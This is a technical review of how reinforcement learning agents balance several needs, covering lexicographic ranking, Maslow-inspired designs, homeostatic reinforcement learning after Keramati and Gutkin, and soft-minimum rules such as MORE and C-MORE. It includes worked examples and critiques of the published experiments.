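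Qiu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated two-dimensional map with an obstacle. In one version the agent had to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle, reach a green goal and reach a red goal, in that order of priority. The table shows returns after a million training steps, averaged over ten random seeds. LPPO is the policy-gradient method of Skalse and colleagues, and LPA is another projection method.

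| Method | Stay on map | Avoid obstacle | Green goal | Red goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| LPPO | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| New method, always using all objectives | 98 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| New method in full | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Only the full method completed all four subtasks. LPPO earned more from the green goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. Without the random choice of N, the new method did better on the red goal than on the green one, even though green had the higher priority. When Qiu and colleagues swapped the priorities of the two goals, the full method favored the red goal instead.

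Under a strict ranking, though, the full method comes last in this table, because its score of 96 on the top objective is the lowest. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing points to leftover exploration noise and judge each method by whether it completes each subtask. That is sensible, but it amounts to a thresholded ranking, so the evaluation still uses thresholds even though the algorithm no longer does. Without them, two or three points of noise on the top objective would outweigh hundreds of points on lower-priority ones.

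The method is also untested outside small navigation tasks. It assumes a fixed order of priorities, which Qiu and colleagues name as a limitation, and they suggest letting the order change as future work.

### Designs that cite Maslow

Several researchers have taken the hierarchy of needs more directly as a model, but few have tested whether the ranking does any work. Yang (2023), in *Hierarchical Needs-driven Agent Learning Systems*, sets out an Agent Needs Hierarchy with five levels, fixed by hand. Safety is at the bottom, followed by basic needs such as energy and communication, then capability, teaming and learning. Putting safety below energy reverses Maslow's order. The need at each level is a sum over features, with the value of each feature multiplied by its probability given the agent's state, the task and the need at the level below:

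basic need = Σ Bᵢ × P(Bᵢ | state, task, safety need)

Each level therefore depends on the one beneath it, but the formula does not include a rule that an unmet lower need takes over.

Yang then presents a learning algorithm, Bayesian Soft Actor-Critic, as an implementation for single robots. It splits a complex action into a chain of simpler ones, so that each sub-policy depends on the choices before it. For a simulated walking robot, this could mean choosing the movement of one joint in the light of another. The algorithm maximises the ordinary task reward plus a bonus for keeping the sub-policies varied:

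objective = expected sum of [reward + (α/m) × total entropy of the m sub-policies]

None of the five needs appears in the chain. It orders parts of an action, and that order is unrelated to the priority of safety over teamwork. Yang uses the hierarchy as a label for a separate learning method and reports no experiment on the hierarchy itself.

In Moyo's *Creating Hierarchical Dispositions of Needs in an Agent* (2024), the agent learns the levels. A second network receives the same state as the agent and outputs three signals, r₁, r₂ and r₃, which modify the task reward R. Moyo's formula simplifies to

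r = R × [1 + r₁(1 + r₂(1 + r₃))]

The formula contains a kind of hierarchy, because r₂ and r₃ have no effect if r₁ is zero, and r₃ has no effect if r₂ is zero. But it rescales a single reward by an amount that depends on the state. It doesn't put one objective ahead of another, and the signals don't correspond to any named need.

Moyo tested this on Pendulum-v1, a standard task in which the agent swings a pendulum upright and holds it there. The modified agent learned faster than one trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. In a separate run based on another existing method, adding the signals improved the average score from about −155 to −125. The improvement may well be real, but it is hard to attribute to a hierarchy of needs because Pendulum has only one objective. Its reward is also never above zero, so whenever R is negative, raising the bracket lowers r. This conflicts with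 Moyo's explanation that the agent has to raise the signals and the task reward together.

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) follows Maslow most closely, although its agent has a fixed policy and doesn't learn. The agent is a simulated person in a grid world where different squares meet different needs. Each of the five needs has a level that decays over time. The agent works on the lowest need in the hierarchy that is below its threshold, and stays on the square that meets it until the need is full or a lower one becomes urgent. Separate levels for starting and stopping help to prevent dithering. On the three tiles, an agent that eats until its stock of food reaches 1 and returns when it falls to 0 crosses the middle less often. It gains about 0.003 of drink per step instead of 0.002, but its drink falls by 0.9 each time it eats.

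Lehman wanted to show how products designed to hold people's attention can harm them. He added squares that attract the agent strongly but satisfy its need for belonging only slowly, much as scrolling through social media may ease loneliness without ending it. The agent spent longer on these squares and met fewer of its needs on average, and the effect was bigger the more slowly the squares satisfied the need. When Lehman had an optimiser redesign the world to maximise the time the agent spent on such squares, the optimiser filled it with attractive squares that satisfied little.

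The experiment shows a weakness in agents that rank their needs. If anything makes one need slow to fill, the agent stays on that level and leaves the needs above it unmet, even if they would be easy to meet. By the time the agent has filled its need for belonging, it may also be hungry again. The experiment is not evidence about whether Maslow was right about people, and Lehman does not claim that it is.

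### Language models with need levels

Since 2025, researchers have also given Maslow's needs to characters played by language models. *Humanoid Artificial Consciousness Designed with Large Language Model Based on Psychoanalysis* (2025) gives each of 16 characters a personality type and a rank from 1 to 5 for each of the five needs. The ranks are part of the character description and differ between characters. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), a social simulator, includes a scenario in which workers in a virtual company progress from physiological needs towards self-actualisation as work pressure, leadership style and other factors affect them.

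Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, provide actual measurements. Their agents imitate the daily lives of city residents. Hunger and fatigue follow a simple equation:

new need = old need + natural increase − amount satisfied by the last action

The result cannot exceed a maximum. For needs such as safety and company, a language model reads a description of recent events and estimates how much each need has changed. The agent then generates possible actions for its active need, and the model scores them by difficulty, social norms and the character's attitude.

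Yan and colleagues compared the agents' movements with those of 159 people in Beijing over seven days. Removing the part of the system that handles needs raised the error in how far the agents ranged from 0.023 to 0.371, and the error in the number of places they visited per day from 0.038 to 0.433. This is good evidence that giving agents changing needs makes their movements more lifelike, but it isn't evidence for Maslow's order, because the comparison removes all the needs together and the equations update each need separately, with no rule that a lower one comes first. A fair test of the ranking would keep the same needs and shuffle their order. Act2Loc, an existing model of human movement, came very close to the new agents on these two measures, with errors of 0.024 and 0.042. The new agents' clearest advantage over it was in reproducing the number and sequence of people's intentions.

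### Never trading safety away

The case for ranking is strongest when one need matters more than everything else. With a weighted sum, the designer has to guess how large the rewards for curiosity might become and set the weight on energy high enough to beat them, whereas a ranking puts energy first however large those rewards are. Skalse and colleagues add that the designer doesn't need to know how safe an agent can be in a given environment, because an agent that ranks safety first aims to be as safe as possible. Methods that impose a fixed limit on risk do require this knowledge. If the limit is too strict, no policy satisfies it, and if it is too loose, the agent may take risks it could have avoided.

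If no amount of reward can justify a loss of safety, then even the tiniest gain in safety justifies giving up all the reward. Skalse and colleagues saw something like this in GridNav, a grid with a goal and some unsafe squares, where a random push moves the agent on one step in ten. Their value-based learner was the safest method they compared, but it earned no reward. They don't explain why, but with random pushes any route near an unsafe square carries some risk, and an agent that strictly ranks safety first would refuse that risk for any reward. Their two policy-gradient versions were less safe but earned more than every other method.

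In a second test, the agent drove a car through a busy junction, with avoiding collisions ranked above reaching the destination. None of the methods learned to avoid collisions much better than an agent acting at random, but they did get better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, since the agent pursues the second objective when the first proves too hard. This behavior is worrying in a car, because a designer who ranked safety first might expect the car to hold back until it could cross safely, as a person dominated by Maslow's need for safety presumably would. The guarantee also covers only the policy the agent eventually learns, and Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms do not keep the agent safe while it learns.

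Ranking therefore suits a need that the agent can fully secure and then stop attending to, such as having enough charge to get home. It works badly for food and drink, because they are equally vital and each runs down while the agent attends to the other. Their priority has to depend on how short the agent is of each. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) proposes a chatbot that works this way, with needs such as competence, reducing uncertainty and caring for the user. It keeps each need within a target band, without ranking them. The urge to act on a need is its importance multiplied by a non-linear function of its distance from the target, so a small gap has little effect, while a large one can put any need first.

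## Keeping internal variables near a set point

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent's priorities depend on how far each internal variable is from its set point, so they shift as those variables change. Animals' priorities shift in the same way. A thirsty animal puts drinking first until it has drunk, and then hunger may take over. A designer who ranks needs instead fixes their order in advance.

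### Hull's theory of drives

In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that bodily needs produce drives and that an outcome is rewarding because it reduces a drive. A food pellet makes a hungry rat less hungry, so the rat repeats whatever it did to get the pellet. Drive reduction was the dominant theory of motivation in psychology during the 1940s and 1950s, but several findings counted against it.

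Animals will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories, and they don't find food injected into a vein rewarding even though it meets a need. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) cites a 1952 experiment in which rats quickly learned to run down an alley for milk they could drink, but not for milk delivered straight to the stomach through a tube. Animals also eat and drink before they are short of anything, and they will work for a light that signals food, although the light itself reduces no drive. Hull's drive-reduction theory also left open how a hungry animal finds the series of actions that leads to a meal.

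Reinforcement learning methods such as Q-learning pass the value of a reward back to the cues and actions that led up to it, but they take the reward itself as given. Keramati and Gutkin combined reinforcement learning with drive reduction theory by treating a reduction in drive as the reward, so the agent learns behaviour that reduces its drives.

### Distance from the set points

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give the fullest version of the theory. The agent's internal state is a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, each with a set point h₁*, h₂* and so on. The drive D measures how far the whole list is from its set points:

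D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m are free parameters. When both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

The simplest useful case has n = 2 and m = 1, so D is the sum of the squared deviations. Suppose the set points for food and drink are both 10, and the agent has 8 units of food and 4 of drink. Its drive is 2² + 6² = 40. A unit of drink lowers this to 2² + 5² = 29, which gives a reward of 11. A unit of food lowers it to 1² + 6² = 37, which gives a reward of 3. The agent therefore does best to drink first, even though D weights food and drink equally. Once drink has reached 10, another unit takes it past the set point and gives a reward of −1.

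A need of this kind can be filled, so a larger portion is not always better. For an agent that starts with 8 units of food, a portion of one unit gives a reward of 3, two units give 4, three give 3, four give 0, and five give −5. Earlier models calculated reward by multiplying the portion size by the animal's hunger, so a larger portion always gave more reward. Keramati and Gutkin show that this product is the linear approximation to their own reward and is accurate only for small portions.

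With m = 1, though, hunger has no effect on the reward for a drink. Keramati and Gutkin wanted needs to compete, since a very thirsty animal loses interest in food, and they wanted food to be more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Both effects appear when n > m > 1. Their 2011 paper prints this condition with n and m swapped, which would make food less rewarding to a hungrier animal. The table gives the reward for one unit of food under three choices of exponents.

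| Exponents | 2 short of food, drink at set point | 6 short of food, drink at set point | 2 short of food, 6 short of drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, m = 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| n = 2, m = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| n = 4, m = 2 | 3 | 11 | 0.21 |

Thirst does not change the value of food in the first row, and hunger alone does not change it in the second. Only the third row shows both effects, with thirst cutting the value of a unit of food from 3 to 0.21. The largest shortage then dominates the agent's behaviour, as it does under the soft-minimum rules that Rolf and others designed to produce this result.

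The same arithmetic solves the three-tile problem. If the squared shortages are summed, the reward for a small step is roughly twice the food shortage times the food gained, plus twice the drink shortage times the drink gained. This is a weighted sum whose weights are proportional to the shortages. Suppose both stocks start 10 units short. The weight on drink relative to food is 1, so the agent eats. After four steps of eating, the shortages are 9.6 and 10.36, and the relative weight is about 1.08. This is far enough past the balance point that an agent acting on its current weights crosses to the drink, and drinking brings the weight back down.

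The agent also gains nothing by letting itself get thirsty first, because it loses as much reward while becoming thirsty as it later gains by drinking. Under the earlier rule for changing weights, it could gain reward this way.

### Why maximising reward minimises drive

Keramati and Gutkin's central result is a proof that an agent which maximises discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set points. Call the starting drive D₀ and the drives after each later step D₁, D₂ and so on. The discounted rewards add up to

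(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. The first bracket subtracts the whole of D₁ and the second adds back γ times D₁, so what remains is −(1 − γ)D₁. The same happens to D₂ one step later, with an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1. It can therefore raise the total only by reducing the second bracket, the discounted sum of later drives.

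The agent with 8 units of food and 4 of drink illustrates this. Suppose it takes one unit of either per step, its drive is the sum of squared deviations from the set points, and γ = 0.9. If it always takes whichever unit earns more reward, its drive falls from 40 through 29, 20, 13, 8, 5, 2 and 1 to 0. If it eats its fill before drinking, its drive falls from 40 through 37, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1 to 0. The discounted drives sum to about 68.4 on the first path and 110.1 on the second, so the formula gives the first path a higher total reward (40 − 6.8 = 33.2) than the second (40 − 11.0 = 29.0).

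Without discounting (γ = 1), both paths earn a total reward of 40, because the intermediate drives cancel and leave the starting drive minus the final one. An agent could nearly die of thirst, recover, and finish with the same total as one that had stayed comfortable throughout. Keramati and Gutkin compare the problem to a hill walk between a drop-off and a pick-up point, with height standing for drive. The net change in height is the same on every route. If earlier descents count for more, the walker does best to go down at once and stay at the bottom for as long as possible.

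Discounting gives the route a value here, although it could lead Wawerla and Vaughan's robot to drain its battery. But the formula also discounts the drives, so a severe shortage far in the future still has little weight, and an agent that discounts steeply may do nothing to prevent it.

The published proof also assumes that every path ends at the set point. If a path of w steps ends elsewhere, a term −γʷ × (final drive) remains. This term approaches zero for an agent that runs indefinitely with a bounded drive, so the result still holds in that case.

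Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the theory, point out a connection to reward shaping, a technique that adds hints to a reward without changing which policy is best. One can split the homeostatic reward into two parts:

D(before) − D(after) = [D(before) − γD(after)] − (1 − γ)D(after)

The part in square brackets is a shaping term. Its discounted sum is D₀ whatever the agent does, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The rest is a small penalty at each step, proportional to the current drive. The penalty alone would give the same best policy, but with the full reward the agent learns immediately whether an action helped.

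The agent must know its internal levels, because the same drink gives a reward of 11 in one internal state and −1 in another. The levels therefore become part of its state, for the same reason that an augmented state includes a record of past rewards. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledged in 2011 that this makes learning from a table of values close to impossible in practice. With 20 distinguishable levels per need, two needs give 400 combinations for each location, and four give 160,000.

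### What the theory explains in animals

In a progressive-ratio experiment, a rat must press a lever more times for each successive reward, and the experimenter records when it gives up. Rats persist longer for larger portions and when they are hungrier, as the theory requires. Needs also compete with each other. Thirst impairs responses that animals have learned for food, and a shortage of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus. None of this strongly supports the particular formula, because Keramati and Gutkin chose its exponents to produce these effects.

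Risk aversion follows from the same curve. An agent with 8 units of food gets a reward of 3 from a certain unit. A coin toss between two units and nothing gives a reward of 4 or 0, an average of 2. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent moved between two compartments that supplied the same average energy, one steadily and one erratically, and it learned to prefer the steady one. The theory only partly matches prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, although Yoshida and colleagues call the two compatible. Losses weigh more than gains in both, since the agent's reward is −5 for losing a unit of food and 3 for gaining one. But prospect theory also has people gamble to avoid a loss, whereas the homeostatic agent prefers a certain loss of one unit, with a reward of −5, to a coin toss between losing two and losing none, with an average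 reward of −6. Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper lists this asymmetry between risky gains and risky losses among the things the theory did not yet explain.

Anticipation was harder for Hull to explain, because an animal that acts before it has any need increases its drive. In a 1980 experiment, rats received an injection of alcohol each day after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and the rats' temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

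The 2011 paper works out how strong such a response should be, using shivering as its example. Suppose the cold will lower an animal's temperature by L degrees one step after a cue, and the animal can raise it by k degrees beforehand. One step later the temperature returns to normal. With squared deviations, the total reward is

−(1 − γ)[k² + γ(L − k)²]

This is highest when k = γL / (1 + γ), which is close to L/2 when γ is close to 1. An animal that expects a drop of two degrees should therefore warm itself by about one degree. It is then one degree too warm and later one degree too cold, so its squared deviations total about 2. If it did nothing, it would be two degrees too cold once, for a total of about 4. If γ is exactly 1, every choice of k yields zero, so the animal has no reason to prepare.

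For the alcohol experiment, Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that chose between warming up and doing nothing after the cue. The agents learned to warm up, so their temperature rose above the set point when no alcohol followed. Keramati and Gutkin fitted the parameters to data from the eight training days, and the simulation reproduced the results from the later days without further adjustment, which makes this one of the better tests of the theory.

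To account for tube feeding and saccharin, Keramati and Gutkin add the assumption that the brain estimates from taste and smell, before digestion, how much an outcome will reduce the drive. The reward depends on this estimate, while the internal state changes by the real amount. The estimated benefit is zero for water delivered through a tube, which has no taste, and too high for saccharin, which tastes like sugar.

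An experiment from 1969 separated the effect of tasting water from the effect of absorbing it. Thirsty pigeons learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one, which gave water by mouth to one group and through a stomach tube to the other. The first group switched to the yellow key, then pecked more slowly as their thirst faded. The second group never switched to it, although it would have met their need just as well. When birds received part of their water by each route, they stopped after the same total amount however it was divided. The simulation reproduced these results. Taste determined what the agents learned, and the water they absorbed determined when they stopped.

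Yoshida and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 that separated a drink's taste from its later effects and found that mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. They still read this as support for the assumption that animals estimate a drink's effect from its taste, since animals may learn those estimates from what happens after swallowing. But Keramati and Gutkin's proof holds only if the estimates are right on average, so an animal or robot with biased estimates can maximise its reward while its real needs go unmet.

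To model overeating, they added a bonus T for very palatable food, which the animal receives whether or not it is hungry:

reward = D(before) − D(after) + T

When deviations are squared, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T divided by twice the nutritional content of a portion. If each bite adds one unit of food and T is 4, the agent eats until it has 12 units instead of 10. In the simulations, agents that started 50 units short stopped at the set point when eating ordinary food but went beyond it when eating palatable food. They also chose the palatable food when offered both. Keramati and Gutkin added the bonus to the theory based on findings that palatable food stimulates the brain's reward system independently of hunger. Drive reduction alone would not have predicted overeating.

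A habit-like learner such as Q-learning stores the value of each action but not its outcome, so when a rat trained while slightly hungry becomes very hungry, the learner has no way to determine which values to raise. In their 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it multiplies all of them by the ratio of the new drive to the old one. Doubling the drive then makes the rat press harder for both food and water, an effect much like the general arousal Hull described. The correction is exact only if all the needs have grown in the same proportion.

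### Objections from the reviewers

The journal eLife rejected Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, then accepted a revised version after an appeal. It published the reviews, which include most of the serious objections to the theory, along with the replies.

The editors first raised the obvious objection that people and many animals overeat and take drugs. Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding simulations of overeating and left addiction to separate work. The simulations show how the theory can accommodate such behaviour if something interferes with the reward, but they don't establish that the interference Keramati and Gutkin chose is the real cause.

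Another reviewer objected that the proof holds only under its premises. The theory defines reward as a reduction in distance from the set points, so maximising reward unsurprisingly keeps that distance small. The theory also does not cover some rewards, such as those of sex. Keramati and Gutkin added the words "within this framework" to the claim. The objection is sound, but it matters less to an engineer, who can build this reward into an agent and rely on the proof, than to a biologist, who wants to know whether animals have such a reward.

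The theory's explanation of discounting drew the sharpest criticism. According to the theory, animals discount future rewards because they would otherwise have no reason to avoid a long detour through dangerous states. One reviewer objected that an animal whose temperature reaches 45°C cannot recover, so no such detour exists, and that uncertainty about the future is a more plausible reason to discount. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation.

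They also simulated how an agent might learn to avoid fatal states without visiting them. The agent starts 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and moves one unit up or down at each step. It is unlikely to go far in the wrong direction, because the chance of ten wrong steps in a row is about one in a thousand, and each wrong step is punished, which makes the agent less likely to repeat it the next time it visits that state. Over a million steps, one agent never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that each took 1,500 steps, however, the furthest reached 61 units, about twice the starting distance. If 50 had been fatal, at least one agent would have died while learning. The protection also depends on small, reversible steps, so it would not help a robot that can drive off a ledge in one step.

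A reviewer who identified themselves as the originator of the free-energy principle, a theory in which organisms act to avoid states that are improbable for their kind, objected that free parameters such as n, m and γ undermine Keramati and Gutkin's claim to describe optimal behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin replied by relating the two theories. If the probability of finding an animal in a given internal state is proportional to e⁻ᴰ, where D is the drive, then the drive equals the state's improbability, measured as a negative logarithm, up to a constant. The exponents n and m then describe which internal states are typical of the species, although researchers still have to measure them.

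A third reviewer doubted that the theory could be falsified, and the final paper lists five predictions. One is that a very large portion should be worth less than a moderate one, because it overshoots the set point. Another is that if an animal has been pressing a lever for one gram of food and suddenly gets an eighth of a gram, it should press in a short burst and then settle at a new rate. Older feedback models predict a direct change from one steady rate to the other. The paper also predicts that animals can learn deliberate acts of preparation, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold, as well as reflexes such as shivering.

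### Needs that run down by themselves

In the original theory, the internal state changes only when the agent acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent needs to reach its set points only once and can then never act again. The theory also discounts rewards per action instead of per unit of time, so an hour-long action discounts later rewards no more than a one-second action.

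Their version runs in continuous time. The internal state drifts whether or not the agent acts, because its body uses up resources, its movements cost effort, and chance events intervene. The agent senses how far each variable is from its set point, but it doesn't know at first how its body or its surroundings work. It tries to minimise J, the expected total of its discounted drive over all future time. For the best policy, J satisfies a continuous counterpart of the Bellman equation, known as the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. When chance plays no part, this is

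−ln(γ) × J = the minimum over actions of (drive + rate at which the action changes J)

If nothing ever changed, the rate would be zero and J would be the drive divided by −ln(γ). With γ = 0.9 per hour, a constant drive of 1 would give a J of about 9.5. The agent can lower J through its choice of actions. Laurencon and colleagues train neural networks to satisfy this equation instead of using Q-learning. Q-learning becomes unreliable when time steps are very short, because a single action then changes so little that all the actions in a state have nearly the same value.

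The link between reward and drive still holds when internal variables drift, provided that the reward includes changes the agent did not cause. Suppose drive is the squared distance from a set point of 10, and an agent's food level falls from 10 to 8 by itself before the agent eats two units. If the reward includes both changes, the agent loses 4 and then gains 4. If only meals counted, it would earn 4 for eating at 8 and 16 for waiting until 6 and then eating back up to 10, so it would learn to starve itself between meals.

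Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, tested the approach in a simulated square with two fixed resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. The agent could walk, run, head for a resource, consume it or rest. Moving too long without a break caused muscle fatigue, and going too long without recovering caused a separate sleep fatigue. The agent learned to keep its internal state near the set points without weights marking any need as more urgent than another. The experiment shows that the mathematics works for a body whose reserves are always running down, but it was an easy test because there were only two resources and they never moved.

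### Beyond bodily needs

Keramati and Gutkin restricted their theory to needs that the body regulates, and named social rewards and novelty as unsolved cases. Yoshida and colleagues go further, citing a proposal that people treat financial goals as set points, so that the value of money depends on how far someone is from the goal. They also cite work on the hypothalamus, the brain region that regulates hunger and temperature. In 2025, Liu, Rahman and others identified a circuit there that appears to regulate social contact in a similar way, so a lonely animal would seek company much as a hungry one seeks food. Hunger also affects how animals help others and care for their young, which suggests that bodily and social needs compete in the same system.

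Curiosity is harder to model with a set point. The review treats rewards for novelty as a supplement that helps a homeostatic agent explore, and does not give novelty its own set point. A designer who wants curiosity to stop at some level would still have to choose that level and decide how to measure it.

When needs affect one another, letting one variable move away from its set point for a while can reduce the total deviation over time. During an infection, for example, the body lets its temperature rise above normal because this helps the immune system recover, which makes the total deviation over the illness smaller. An agent that minimises its long-run drive can learn to accept such temporary deviations. Agents can also learn movements without being rewarded for them directly. In simulations by Yoshida, Daikoku and others, an agent learned to walk because it had to reach its food. The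 review lists versions that learn from camera images, and one that has run on a real robot.

It also describes uses in psychiatry. Hall and colleagues suggest that a distorted drive function may explain why some people with depression stop enjoying food. Keramati and others have modelled cocaine addiction with a set point that moves as the user takes the drug, so the user needs more of it.

### One learner or one for each need

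The drive combines all the needs into one number, so a single learner can handle them together. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, asked whether separate learners would do better. They used a small grid with four resources that never ran out, one in each corner. The agent could see the squares around it and its four internal levels. At each step it moved in one of four directions, and each level rose by the amount of the corresponding resource on the new square, then fell by 0.004. Every level started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. Each agent ran for 30,000 steps without a reset, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

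The single-learner agent had one neural network, trained on the reduction in the overall drive with n = 4 and m = 2. The modular agent had four smaller networks with the same total number of parameters. Each of the four received the same information but only the reward for its own need. The agent added up the four networks' values for each direction and chose the direction with the highest total.

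Dulberg and colleagues first varied how long the agents explored. Both kinds of agent started by moving at random and reduced this to 1% of steps over a period of 1 to 10,000 steps. The single network did better the longer it explored. The modular agent did equally well whatever the period, and with almost no random exploration it matched or beat the best single networks. They suggest that pursuing one need also serves as exploration for the others, so that when the agent goes to one corner because it is thirsty, the network for food learns what is there. The comparison seems fair, since they tuned the discount factor for the single network and then gave the modular agent the same one. That factor was only 0.5, however, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of its value.

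Halfway through a second test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth internal level at 20, far above its set point, where the agent could not change it. The single network lost control of the other three needs and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent was almost unaffected. Dulberg and colleagues attribute this to the separate networks, but the two agents also had different rewards. With n = 4 and m = 2, one large deviation leaves the single network almost no reward for meeting any other need. Suppose the other three needs are each one unit short. Filling one of them gives the single network a reward of about 0.32 if the fourth need is at its set point, but only about 0.002 if the fourth is 15 units too high. The corresponding module receives 1 in both cases because its reward ignores the other needs. At least part of the single network's trouble may therefore come from the competition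 between needs that Keramati and Gutkin built into the drive. Basing both agents' rewards on summed squared deviations would separate the two explanations.

Separate learners each estimate future value as if they will choose all the later actions themselves, so a learner for drink can assume actions that the learner for food may override. Each learner could instead estimate value from what the whole agent will actually do. However, the 2025 preprint *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* notes that such learners acquire poor values when shifts in need drastically change the agent's behaviour, as they do in any agent that switches between food and drink.

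The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), repeated the comparison in a wider range of environments. Modular agents again explored without being made to and adapted better when the environment changed. They also kept their internal levels stable as the number of needs grew. The supporting analysis attributes this stability to better exploration and more efficient representations, since each network only has to learn what matters to one need.

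## Favouring the worst-met need: soft-minimum rules

Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent adds the values from its separate networks, so a high enough value for one need can outweigh the other three. Matthias Rolf's MORE also learns a separate value for each need, but it applies an exponential function to each value before adding them, so the worst-met need counts most.

### Needs that cannot pay for each other

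Rolf argued for MORE in 2020 on the grounds that needs are not interchangeable. Extra food doesn't relieve thirst, for example, and a full battery doesn't repair a broken wheel. Yet in a weighted sum, a large enough surplus of one thing can cancel a shortage of any other. Al-Husaini and Rolf developed the rule further, aiming for a score that an agent can satisfy only by meeting all its needs in a balanced way.

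An agent can sometimes turn one resource into another, for example by using charge to reach a repair bay. The argument still holds in this case, because the trip lowers the value for energy and raises the value for physical integrity, so the separate values already reflect the exchange. The argument is weaker for objectives that are not really needs, such as money, which can buy both food and drink, or novelty, since an agent that has plenty of everything else is in little danger without it.

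The MORE score is

score = −[exp(−V₁) + exp(−V₂) + …]

where V₁, V₂ and so on are the values of the separate needs. Each term is negative and shrinks towards zero as the need is better met. Suppose the values are (1, 3). The score is −(0.368 + 0.050) = −0.418. Raising the first need by 1 brings the score to −0.185, a gain of 0.233. Raising the second by 1 brings it to −0.386, a gain of only 0.031. A weighted sum with equal weights would rise by 1 in both cases.

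A small improvement in need k raises the score by the size of the improvement times exp(−Vₖ), so the exponential acts as a weight on that need. The weight grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time the value falls by one, from 0.05 at a value of 3 to 1 at zero and 20 at −3. On the three tiles, MORE's score therefore raises the weight on drink as the agent gets thirstier, which an earlier solution needed a hand-written rule to do.

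In MORE, the relative weight of two needs depends only on the difference between their levels. At (1, 3) the first need weighs 7.4 times as much as the second, and the same is true at (11, 13), where both are well met. With a homeostatic drive based on squared deviations, the relative weight depends instead on the ratio of the two shortages. MORE has no set point, and a surplus never lowers the score.

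The rule is a soft minimum because it ranks outcomes almost as the lowest value alone would. Taking −ln of the bracketed sum converts the score back to the scale of the values. For (1, 3) this gives 0.87, slightly below the lower value. With two needs, the converted score is always below the minimum, but by no more than ln 2, or about 0.69. Therefore (1.7, 1.7) ranks above (1, x) however large x is. A surplus in one need can make up for a small shortfall in another, but not a large one.

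The approximation gets looser as the number of needs K grows, because the gap can be as large as ln K. Many mild shortfalls can then outweigh one serious one. An agent with 100 needs, all at 3, scores −4.98. If one need is at −1 and the other 99 are at 10, it scores −2.72, which is better even though its worst need is four units lower.

A strict minimum avoids this problem but creates a worse one. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) point out that with dozens of objectives, almost any action will harm at least one, so doing nothing will usually win. They call this decision paralysis. If an action lowers one value from 0 to −0.5 and raises another from 0 to 2, a strict minimum rejects it because the lowest value has fallen, but MORE accepts it because the score rises from −2 to −1.78. Smith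 and colleagues also suggest that an agent should ask a human for help when the non-linear rule vetoes an action that a plain sum would have chosen and the agent has no other usable plan.

### Priority as an artificial deficit

MORE treats all needs alike, which is a poor fit for curiosity and survival. Al-Husaini and Rolf (2021), in *Priority-objective reinforcement learning*, added a constant to the rule that lets the designer put some needs first. In the resulting rule, C-MORE, each need has its own constant cₖ:

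score = −[exp(−(V₁ − c₁)) + exp(−(V₂ − c₂)) + …]

A positive constant makes a need look worse met than it is, which Al-Husaini and Rolf call a synthetic deficit. With c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 0, the values (1, 3) enter the rule as (−1, 3). Raising the first need by 1 now gains 1.718, while raising the second by 1 still gains 0.031. The first gain is about 55 times the second, up from about 7 times without the constant.

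Since exp(−(V − c)) equals exp(c) × exp(−V), subtracting 2 from V multiplies that need's term by about 7.4, and subtracting 5 multiplies it by about 148. C-MORE therefore combines fixed weights, which the designer picks, with the changing weights of MORE.

Al-Husaini and Rolf explain a constant of 5 as the amount of value the agent has to build up and maintain on one need before the others become equally important. This is exact only while the others are at zero. If the second need is at 3, the first has to reach 8 before the two are equally important. The offset of 5 applies however high the values rise, whereas a thresholded ranking stops prioritising a need once it reaches its threshold.

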